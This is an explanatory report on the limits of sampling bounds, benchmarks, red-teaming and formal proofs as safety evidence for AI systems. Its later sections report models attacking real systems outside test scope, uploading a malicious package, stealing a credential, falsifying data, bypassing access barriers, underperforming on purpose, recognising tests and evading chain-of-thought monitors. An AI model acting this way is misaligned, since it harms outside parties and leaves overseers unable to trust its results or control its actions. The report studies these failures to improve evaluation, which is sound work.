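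Computers have become much faster since 1993, and a modern graphics processor can run a small network billions of times in an afternoon. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. They accept that very long simulated tests are now feasible, but argue that the main doubt now concerns the test equipment and the procedure for deciding whether each answer is correct. Suppose a simulator leaves out a weather condition that occurs once in a million hours and in which the network always fails. Three billion simulated hours without a failure would then support a claimed failure rate a thousand times too low. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the idea that their work implies one numerical limit for all software. The lowest failure rate someone can credibly claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

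### What earlier evidence can add

A regulator usually knows something about a system before testing starts. The developer may have a good record, or the design may resemble one that has worked for years. With Bayesian statistics, the assessor can use such evidence to state a degree of belief before the test, called a prior, and then update it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini first calculate what an assessor with almost no prior view should believe. After t₀ clean hours, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

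t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000 hours, and about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. They then work out what an assessor would have to believe before the test to give the system an even chance of lasting a million hours after it. In one of their examples, the assessor must already have put that chance at 46%. The test raised it only to 50%, so nearly all of the confidence came from what the assessor already believed.

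A developer's record supports such a prior only weakly. If a method has produced n acceptable systems in n attempts, and the assessor had no view at the start, the probability that the next one is acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the next system still has a one-in-twelve chance of being unacceptable. This calculation also assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones in every way that matters, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that combining a good record with clean tests helps, but not dramatically.

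Evidence that a system has no faults at all can justify more confidence. Suppose an assessor who has checked a proof is 90% sure that a network never fails, and believes that otherwise it fails about once in 10,000 hours. After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the assessor should be 91% sure, and after 30,000 hours, more than 99% sure. But if the assessor believes that a faulty network would fail only once in a billion hours, the assessor should still be 90% sure after 30,000 hours without a failure.

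Justifying the initial 90% is the hard part. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The verification contest's counts of wrong answers are a useful start, though they come only from contest problems. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) expects expert judgement to continue to play a role, because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in people's knowledge. A regulator can at least ask the expert to state the prior, so that others can see how much the conclusion depends on it.

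### Test miles for driverless cars

Driverless cars are a practical example of the bound. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, starts from the American rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars' death rate is no higher, a developer would need 275 million miles of driving without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

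Zero deaths is the best case, and to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the developer would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without a reported injury are enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths by test-driving the cars before releasing them to consumers.

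Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo has almost driven that distance. It reported in September 2026 that its cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. Most of the evidence came from the taxi service, so it could not have informed the original decision to allow the cars on the road. Waymo was also changing its system, now in its sixth generation, as the miles accumulated. Strictly speaking, miles driven by an older version are evidence only about that version.

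Waymo's figures to March 2026 cover 221 million miles and show 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The difference is 47 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 3 where human drivers would have had 50. A 95% confidence interval around a count of 3 reaches only about 9, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. The human figures exclude freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

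This comparison does not establish the rate of deaths alone, which are rarer. The required mileage also depends on which human drivers are the benchmark. The safety specialist Koopman notes in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that newer cars are much safer than the average car on the road, which is about 12 years old. If the fair comparison is with people driving new cars, the rate to beat is lower and the required mileage is higher.

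### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can also support a guarantee against small, deliberate changes to an input. Cohen and colleagues set out the best-known method, randomized smoothing, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The developer makes many copies of a photograph, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label. The noise changes each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. This voting procedure is called the smoothed classifier.

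Suppose the winning label would receive a share p of the votes, more than half, if the developer could run infinitely many copies. Then no change to the photograph smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. R is a distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

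The formula comes from considering the worst possible network. Moving the photograph moves the cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. The winning label loses votes fastest if the boundary between the labels is flat and at right angles to the movement. If a share p of the cloud is on the winning side, this boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from the cloud's centre. The label keeps more than half the votes until the centre reaches the boundary.

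The developer has to bound p from a sample, because nobody can run infinitely many copies. If σ is 0.25 and the network labels all 300 noisy copies "cat", the zero-failure bound gives a p of at least 99% with 95% confidence, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58. At 99.9% confidence, the same 300 copies give a p of at least 97.7% and a radius of 0.50. If the network labels all of 100,000 copies "cat", the radius at 95% confidence rises to 1.00. The developer should first pick "cat" as the candidate label using a separate batch, because using the same copies to pick the label and count how often it appears would bias the count.

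The method treats the network as a black box, so it can handle networks far too large for most verifiers. A radius of 0.58 is also four times that of the CIFAR-10 certificates discussed earlier, but making a CIFAR-10 image three brightness steps brighter would still move it outside that radius.

*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) correctly describes these guarantees as probabilistic. If a developer issues 10,000 certificates at 95% confidence, as many as 500 could be false on average. The guarantee also covers only the smoothed classifier. A developer who deploys the original network instead, to avoid running it hundreds of times per photograph, has no guarantee for the product. Text needs a different procedure because nobody can add a small amount of Gaussian noise to a word. A developer could delete or replace words at random, but this requires a different formula and protects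 only against changes of that type.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which NNV used on large networks in the verification contest, guarantees how often a set of answers contains the right one. The developer needs n calibration cases with known answers that played no part in training. For each case, the developer computes a score for how badly the network did, such as 1 minus the probability that it assigned to the correct label. The developer sorts the scores from best to worst and takes as a threshold the score at position

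k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the error rate the developer will accept. For a new input, the system outputs every label whose score is no worse than the threshold. The set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, in which case the set contains the right label. The proof makes no assumption about the network, so the guarantee holds even for a terrible one. However, a terrible network produces very large sets, and a set that contains every possible diagnosis is useless even though it always includes the right one.

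The 90% is an average over both patients and possible calibration samples. Suppose a diagnostic system has 95% coverage overall and 90% of patients have a common condition. Coverage could be 99% for those patients and only 59% for everyone else. The developer can calibrate each group separately, but this requires enough cases from each group and works only for groups chosen in advance. Coverage also depends on which cases are in the calibration sample. With 99 cases and a 90% target, about 6% of samples would give a threshold whose true coverage is below 85%.

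A language model has too many possible answers to list, so a developer can calibrate a filter instead. The filter splits each answer into separate statements, scores how well supported each one is, and deletes those below a threshold. People check a set of calibration answers for false statements, and the developer uses the results to set the threshold so that, on average, 90% of new answers contain no false statement after filtering. The guarantee applies to prompts like those used in calibration. A filter that deletes every statement also satisfies it. Because the 90% is an average, a doctor using the model can't assume that a particular answer has a 90% chance of being free of false statements. The filter may do worst on the questions doctors find hardest.

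### Generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound limits a network's error on new data using its error on the data that trained it. The training error alone is a poor guide, because a large network can memorise its training examples. For a single network chosen before anyone sees the data, a standard inequality limits the probability that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than ε to e^(−2nε²), where n is the number of independent examples. Training, however, picks one network out of a huge number of candidates, and the bound has to hold for all of them. If k bits are enough to write down any candidate, there are at most 2ᵏ, and with 95% confidence

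true error ≤ training error + √((k × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n)

Take a network with 10,000 weights of 8 bits each, trained on 60,000 images. Here k is 80,000, and the bound allows the true error to be up to 68 percentage points above the training error. If the developer had kept back 10,000 images and tested the finished network on them once, k would be zero, and the bound would allow the true error to be only 1.2 points above the test error. A fresh test set is usually much more informative for a regulator than a bound based on training error.

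The formula is uninformative for larger models. For a language model with a billion 16-bit weights, trained on a billion documents, it gives a gap of 235 percentage points, although an error rate cannot exceed 100%. It can't give a smaller gap without more information about the network, because it must also hold for candidates that memorise the training data and learn nothing general.

The developer can improve the bound by compressing the model, since k can be the length of the shortest description the developer finds under a coding scheme fixed in advance. Reducing the gap to 5 points would require compressing this 2-gigabyte model to about 0.9 megabytes, and the bound would then apply to the compressed model. Other bounds replace size with measures such as how far training moved the weights from a starting point fixed in advance, and they can be much tighter. All of these bounds assume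 something about how the examples were drawn, and the many copies and near-copies among web documents may violate those assumptions. Even a valid bound on errors in predicting web text would not limit how often a chatbot gives a user dangerous advice.

### Inputs that differ from the sample

Each of these guarantees depends on where the inputs come from. In the small example, the network violates the requirement y ≤ 0.99 on 1% of inputs drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. If the inputs in use are instead drawn uniformly from 0.9 to 1, it violates the requirement on 10% of them. Statisticians call such a change distribution shift.

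A known shift still allows a bound on the failure rate. If no input is more than c times as likely in use as it was in the sample, the failure rate in use is at most c times the original bound. In the example, c is 20, which gives a limit of 20%, above the true rate of 10%. If the inputs in use include some that the sampling could never have produced, c is infinite and this method gives no bound.

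A driverless car's safety record can vary widely by location. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles and reported the results in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. Overall, Waymo's cars were involved in crashes at a rate 68% lower than human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was relatively small. A regulator in a snowy city would have little reason to expect the overall figure to apply there.

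*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the company Daedalean, treats a match between the inputs in use and those identified during development as essential for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. It discusses runtime monitors that look for inputs outside the expected range. A monitor can help, but someone has to measure its error rate too. The problem seems harder for chatbots, because people change what they ask as they learn what a model can do.

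An attacker produces the most extreme shift in inputs. A failure rate describes inputs that arrive without regard to whether the network fails on them, while an attacker looks for inputs that make it fail. Even an unskilled attacker can succeed by trying many times. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 10,000, someone who sends 10,000 random prompts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. A skilled attacker needs far fewer prompts, and the sampling bound gives no minimum. Randomized smoothing covers even the worst change an attacker can choose, but only within its radius.

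### Dependent, repeated and selective tests

Even when the inputs are right, the bound can also fail if the tests are not independent. Developers often produce many tests from few sources. If 300 prompts consist of 30 questions, each in ten paraphrases, and the network treats all the paraphrases alike, the developer has effectively run only 30 tests. The bound is then 9.5%, not the 1% that the formula gives for 300 tests. Consecutive frames of a video create the same problem.

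Reusing a test set is harder to notice. Suppose a developer runs 20 networks on the same 300 tests, and each network fails on 1% of inputs, with unrelated failures. Each has a 4.9% chance of passing every test, so the chance that at least one does is 63%. The developer can then submit that network with a truthful record of 300 passed tests. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must carefully control how they evaluate several models on one test set, to avoid invalidating their guarantees. If the developer uses the failures to correct the network and then reruns the same tests, passing them all supports no bound on its failure rate.

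The same thing can happen with only one network. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a developer can repeat a test and report only the best run. If the model fails on 1% of answers, independently each time, five runs of 300 prompts give a 22% chance of at least one run with no failures. A developer could also blame each failure on a faulty test and restart the count. At the same failure rate, an unchanged model would pass 300 tests in a row after about 1,900 tests on average.

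Correcting for multiple attempts takes surprisingly few extra tests. To keep the overall chance of a false claim at 5%, a developer who tries 20 networks must limit the chance for each one to 0.25%, which takes 597 clean tests per network instead of 299. A regulator can require this correction only if the developer discloses the number of attempts, which the results of the winning run don't show.

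## Benchmarks, red-teaming and other tests without a bound

Most tests of large AI models do not draw random samples from real use. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and its designers often pick tasks because they are difficult or easy to grade. Red-teaming is a search by people or programs for inputs that make a system fail. Both produce only empirical evidence, and much of the safety evidence developers publish about chatbots is of this kind.

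### What a test result establishes

A single test case can prove that a system can fail or that it has a capability, at least under the conditions of the test, however the tester found the case. A search that finds no failures proves that none exist only if it covered every input in the domain. It puts an upper bound on the failure rate only if the tester drew inputs at random from those the system will receive in use. Otherwise, failures may be common just outside the area the tester searched.

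Such a search can still be informative, depending on how likely it was to find a failure that was there. Call this probability d. If a regulator starts out thinking there is an even chance that a model has some dangerous flaw, then after an unsuccessful search the probability is

(1 − d) / (2 − d)

If a network has a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and a search that would find the flaw nine times in ten finds nothing, the chance falls to 9%, whereas after a search that would find it one time in ten, it falls only to 47%. In both cases, the testers could truthfully write that they found no evidence of the flaw.

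Testers rarely know d, but they can learn something about it by running the same test on a system with a known fault. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in September 2026 with a simplified simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of eight ordinary Claude models attacked the simulated company. A ninth, which Anthropic had deliberately trained in a way that encourages cheating on tasks, attacked it in 38% of runs. Without the ninth model's attacks, the other eight results might have meant only that the simulation was broken. Those eight results still don't rule out a flaw that is harder to trigger than the ninth model's.

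### Why test without a bound

Testers can run the actual system. Jia and Rinard, and later Murray, exposed false robustness certificates this way. Like random sampling, testing doesn't need a complete specification, so it can find failures that nobody thought to rule out.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that OpenAI released in September, gives a good example. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, had GPT-6 Astra continue each one in a simulation, and used another model to flag misbehaviour. In one task, where a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, GPT-6 Astra extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Probably no one writing a specification for a debugging assistant would have thought of this.

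### Effort, skill and expiry dates

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests whether models can break into simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported the first model to complete an attack on its simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, took five months to build and had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote: "We expected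 this range to hold for a lot longer."

A negative finding about one of these models went out of date even faster. The testing company Irregular evaluated GPT-6 Astra in September and reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the capabilities it observed "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two testers used different targets, so both results can be correct. But a regulator who took Irregular's finding as a general fact about GPT-6 Astra would have had to abandon it within three months, even though the model had not changed.

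The length of the runs also mattered. GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, so AISI would have missed at least half of its successes by stopping every run after 24 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI thinks better supporting software, larger budgets or a human directing the model could each improve these results.

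AISI switched off the models' safeguards for this test, and nobody was defending the network, although it ran automated protection software. A configuration error also let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. If the 12 runs are treated as independent, there is 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds at least 78% of the time on this network with this head start. That bound doesn't apply to real companies' networks, because AISI did not sample them.

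Detecting rare failures requires many test runs. OpenAI reports that the safety lab Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run GPT-6 Astra only 100 times, there would have been an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

Outside testers sometimes try harder to break a defence than its developers did. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences against adversarial inputs, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to cause a mistake. All nine came from a single conference, and their developers had claimed they would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Athalye and colleagues defeated six completely and one partly. They did not test defences with mathematical certificates.

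The pattern has continued with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 defences, most of which had stopped nearly every attack in their developers' tests. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. In both studies, the testers adapted their attacks to each defence. A real attacker would do the same, so a regulator should give little weight to a defence that has faced only standard attacks.

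### When the environment is not what testers think

Anthropic learned in 2026 that its models had broken into outsiders' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents, all in or around an environment run by Irregular.

That review was also a search with an unknown d, and it missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found in August in a further set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This larger search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents again is some reason to trust the search, but it could still miss a kind of incident that looks quite different.

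In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic's pre-release testing had given no warning of behaviour this severe. None of its earlier cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signs about whether the environment was real with a task that couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. For this failure, d was therefore close to zero, however many tests Anthropic ran.

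Anthropic has since built a simulated version. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic advises caution about the absolute rates because the program running the test tries to provoke bad behaviour, and nobody knows how often similar conditions occur in actual use. Mythos 5's ranking as the worst seems more secure, since it also did worst overall in Anthropic's other replications.

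AISI had an incident too, but it had given its agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) internet access on purpose. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it wanted them to have the tools a real attacker would have. In a few runs, the agents acted against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring, and by October it could resume most of its work. Cutting a test off from the world makes it safer, but also less realistic and easier for a model to recognise as a test.

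### One model, many failure rates

Two reasonable tests of the same behaviour can produce opposite results. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting target outside the permitted scope. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra.

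AISI simulated hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet use, it did so in 2 of 500. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) also reports that the newer model did this more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which reverses the order in OpenAI's test. OpenAI cautions that its result of zero does not show that the model would respect every limit in real settings.

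The table lists results for GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI published, including those from outside testers.

| Unwanted behaviour | Tester | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted target outside the task | OpenAI | 0% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.063% |
| Falsifying data in a research task | Apollo | 0.17% |
| Attacking outside targets, internet ruled out | AISI | 0.4% |
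| Causing harm in office software, without extra instructions | OpenAI | 3.4% |
| Attacking outside targets, internet not mentioned | AISI | 12% |
| Working around a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 19% |

None of these figures is the model's failure rate. Several tests deliberately put the model under pressure, and the failures range from minor to serious. An applicant who could choose which row to show a regulator could pick the one that makes the model look safest.

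### Fresh test items

Test items lose value as they age, because a model may have been trained on them or its developer may have tuned it to do well on them. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, reports that the model scored only 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. Memorisation may not explain the whole gap, since the newer flaws could be harder. Either way, a score of 100% can't show how far the capability extends beyond the test.

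Stale items are more dangerous in a safety test, because a model that has learned to refuse familiar attacks can look safe and still fall for new ones. OpenAI therefore had half of its fixed set of attack prompts written by an attacking program that it had not used to produce training data. After GPT-6 Astra had finished training, OpenAI also built two of its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions. In one, the model never tried to get past an automated reviewer that had rejected its action. In the other, it worked around warnings and access barriers in 19% of runs, down from 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first result is more informative than it would have been on a test from the training data, and the second shows that OpenAI's fresh tests could still find failures.

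### What testers can see

Outside testers often get little time and only partial access. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. For two of those days, it had fast access to a version with a visible chain of thought, the text a model generates while working through a problem before it answers. Apollo had no such access to GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could not compare the two models' reasoning. METR, an independent evaluator, has much better terms for its investigation of the Claude incidents. Anthropic agreed to an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

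Deeper access to a model can change a tester's conclusion. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because its models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. Its researchers later restarted Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now considers the behaviour misaligned. A tester who could only send prompts and read answers would have had trouble discovering this.

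Seeing more of a model doesn't always help, though. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the chain of thought, which repeatedly stated that nothing was real. With that text removed, the program flagged about 50%. Access to the weights allows other checks, such as examining a model's internal activity, but Anthropic says these gave only weak evidence in this case.

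Testers may also need a version of the model without safeguards. AISI switched off GPT-6 Astra's cyber safeguards to learn what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it. Such tests help show what happens if the safeguards fail, but a regulator assessing the public product would also need tests with them on.

### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and never mistakes real use for one. Then

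rate seen in tests = rate in use × (1 − share of tests recognised)

If such a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but recognises 99% of tests, it will misbehave in 0.1% of tests on average. Testers who run 300 tests will have a 74% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. Running more tests of the same kind will bring their estimate closer to 0.1%, not to the 10% rate in real use.

Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at its highest. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the former setting. Apollo concluded that, given the high level of awareness and the short testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. These figures count only awareness that the models put into words, so the true rates could be higher.

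The problem appears to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's November safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model acts as its developer intends. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time and therefore takes similar scores as a sign that alignment is getting worse. That may be too pessimistic about any particular test, but the scores alone can't show whether it is.

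Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. In Anthropic's simulation of its incidents, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. They might have behaved better if they had believed it was real. But in the original incidents, Mythos 5 had said that the real internet was fake, so a regulator can't assume that a model will misbehave only in simulations.

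One remedy is to make tests more like real work. To check its replayed coding tasks, OpenAI asked another model to pick the real record from a pair, one real and one simulated. The model wrongly chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time; guessing would give 50%. GPT-6 Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models.

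GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour across the 54,218 tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. The difference persisted when OpenAI left out cases where either model had mentioned being tested. However, OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and it reports elsewhere that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought are often shorter and contain less incriminating evidence. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to misbehaviour being harder to see.

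Tests of dangerous capabilities have a related weakness, because a model might deliberately underperform. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when instructed to. According to Transformer, an AI news publication, OpenAI wrote that "we would likely be unable to catch it" if the model tried this covertly.

### A randomized trial

A benchmark can show that a model answers biology questions well, but not whether its answers help anyone in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this by randomly assigning 153 novices to do laboratory work either with help from AI models or with only the internet. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much in talent or motivation, and the comparison group shows what novices can do without the models.

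Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI help completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group. With so few successes, a trial of this size would probably miss even a doubling of the completion rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

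The trial also took place in the summer of 2025, so its result was about half a year old when it was published and applies to models that developers have since replaced. The participants were novices, not trained biologists. A regulator could reasonably cite the trial as evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it is poor evidence about a model released in late 2026.

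### Reporting the result

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has drafted guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to decide what to measure before choosing a benchmark, quantify uncertainty, share details of the set-up and qualify their claims accordingly. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) follows part of this advice by giving 95% confidence intervals for the Chinese model's scores on ExploitBench. These intervals account for chance variation in the results, but not for the possibility that a model has seen the tasks before or that a more skilled tester would have got better results from it.

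A useful report of a negative result would therefore also give the number of attempts, the time and money spent on each, the testers' access, the state of the safeguards and how often the model seemed to recognise the test. It should state whether the same test detected the fault in a system known to have one, and give the exact model version and the date, since the finding may not hold for long.

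Even published scores can change. OpenAI released its report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Six days later, it added a warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. On 22 September, it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had run the original test with the wrong configuration.

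## Proposals to prove general-purpose AI safe

Because testing can't cover every case, some researchers want developers to prove powerful AI systems safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known proposal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They note that users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. They argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to supply a quantitative guarantee.

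### World model, specification, verifier

The proofs described so far mostly relate a network's inputs to its outputs. Whether an output injures someone also depends on the world outside the network, so Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier must show that the system meets the specification according to the world model, with either a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure.

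Take a chatbot that recommends insulin doses. In a deliberately simple world model, each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood glucose by between 1 and 3 mmol/L (the usual unit in Europe), and the glucose sensor is accurate to within 1. The specification is that glucose must not fall below 4. If the sensor reads 12, the true level is at least 11, and a dose of d units could bring it down to

11 − 3d

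Two units leave the patient at 5 or above, but three could leave the patient at 2. A few lines of code can do this calculation for every recommendation, allowing the two-unit dose and blocking the three-unit dose. This code is a gatekeeper, a program that releases an AI system's outputs only if it can show they are acceptable. It doesn't need access to the chatbot's weights. Dalrymple and colleagues accept guarantees of this kind even when nobody can interpret the AI system.

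They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. A standardised set of tests is level 2, automated red-teaming is levels 4 and 5, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is level 9. In their view, strong guarantees require level 8 or above, so none of the benchmarks or red-teaming results in the previous section would qualify.

### Programs that carry their own proofs

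*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) goes further, proposing that powerful hardware run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. As with the proof certificates described earlier, a small program could check each proof. The checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, takes about 300 lines of Python. An untrusted AI system could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as it doesn't write the checker. DNA synthesis machines and drones would likewise need a proof of safety before acting.

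Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to write conventional programs that do the same work as language models, or researchers to extract the algorithms a network has learned and turn them into verified code. They don't expect anyone to prove much about the language models directly, because the models' inner workings look "far too messy". They also expect the conversion to work without any loss of performance, which is a large assumption because nobody has yet converted a large language model into a conventional program with the same abilities.

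Tegmark and Omohundro argue that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable AGI, citing Gödel's completeness theorem. If a safety property of a finite machine has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. This reasoning is valid, but the shortest proof that a machine is safe could still be far too long for anyone to find. The argument also covers only violations that are possible within the formal description of the machine. As Dalrymple and colleagues mention, attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

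### Bounding harm when the right theory is unknown

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a bound on the probability of harm that would hold even if nobody knows which world model is correct. Their method keeps a list of possible world models, each with a probability based on the data so far. For a proposed action, it multiplies each model's probability by the chance of harm under that model, picks the model with the largest product, and uses the chance of harm under that model as the bound.

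For an insulin dose, the list might look like this:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient responds normally | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| The patient is unusually sensitive | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| The sensor has failed | 1% | 100% | 1% |

The products add up to an average chance of harm of 2.9%, but the cautious bound is 20%. A gatekeeper that blocks anything above 5% would approve the dose if it used the average and block it if it used the bound. But if the sensor has failed, harm is certain and even the 20% bound is too low.

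Bengio and colleagues prove that if the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, the true theory eventually gains enough probability, as data accumulate, for the bound to hold from then on. The theorem gives no general figure for how much data this takes, and it requires the true theory to be among the candidate theories from the start. When observations depend on one another, as they do for an agent acting over time, the bounds hold only with some probability, and raising that probability makes them looser. A developer would also need data about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave how to produce it to future work.

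### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the Perseverance lander's software fail on its way to the surface of Mars. The guarantee didn't cover the success of the landing, or even software failures caused by a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

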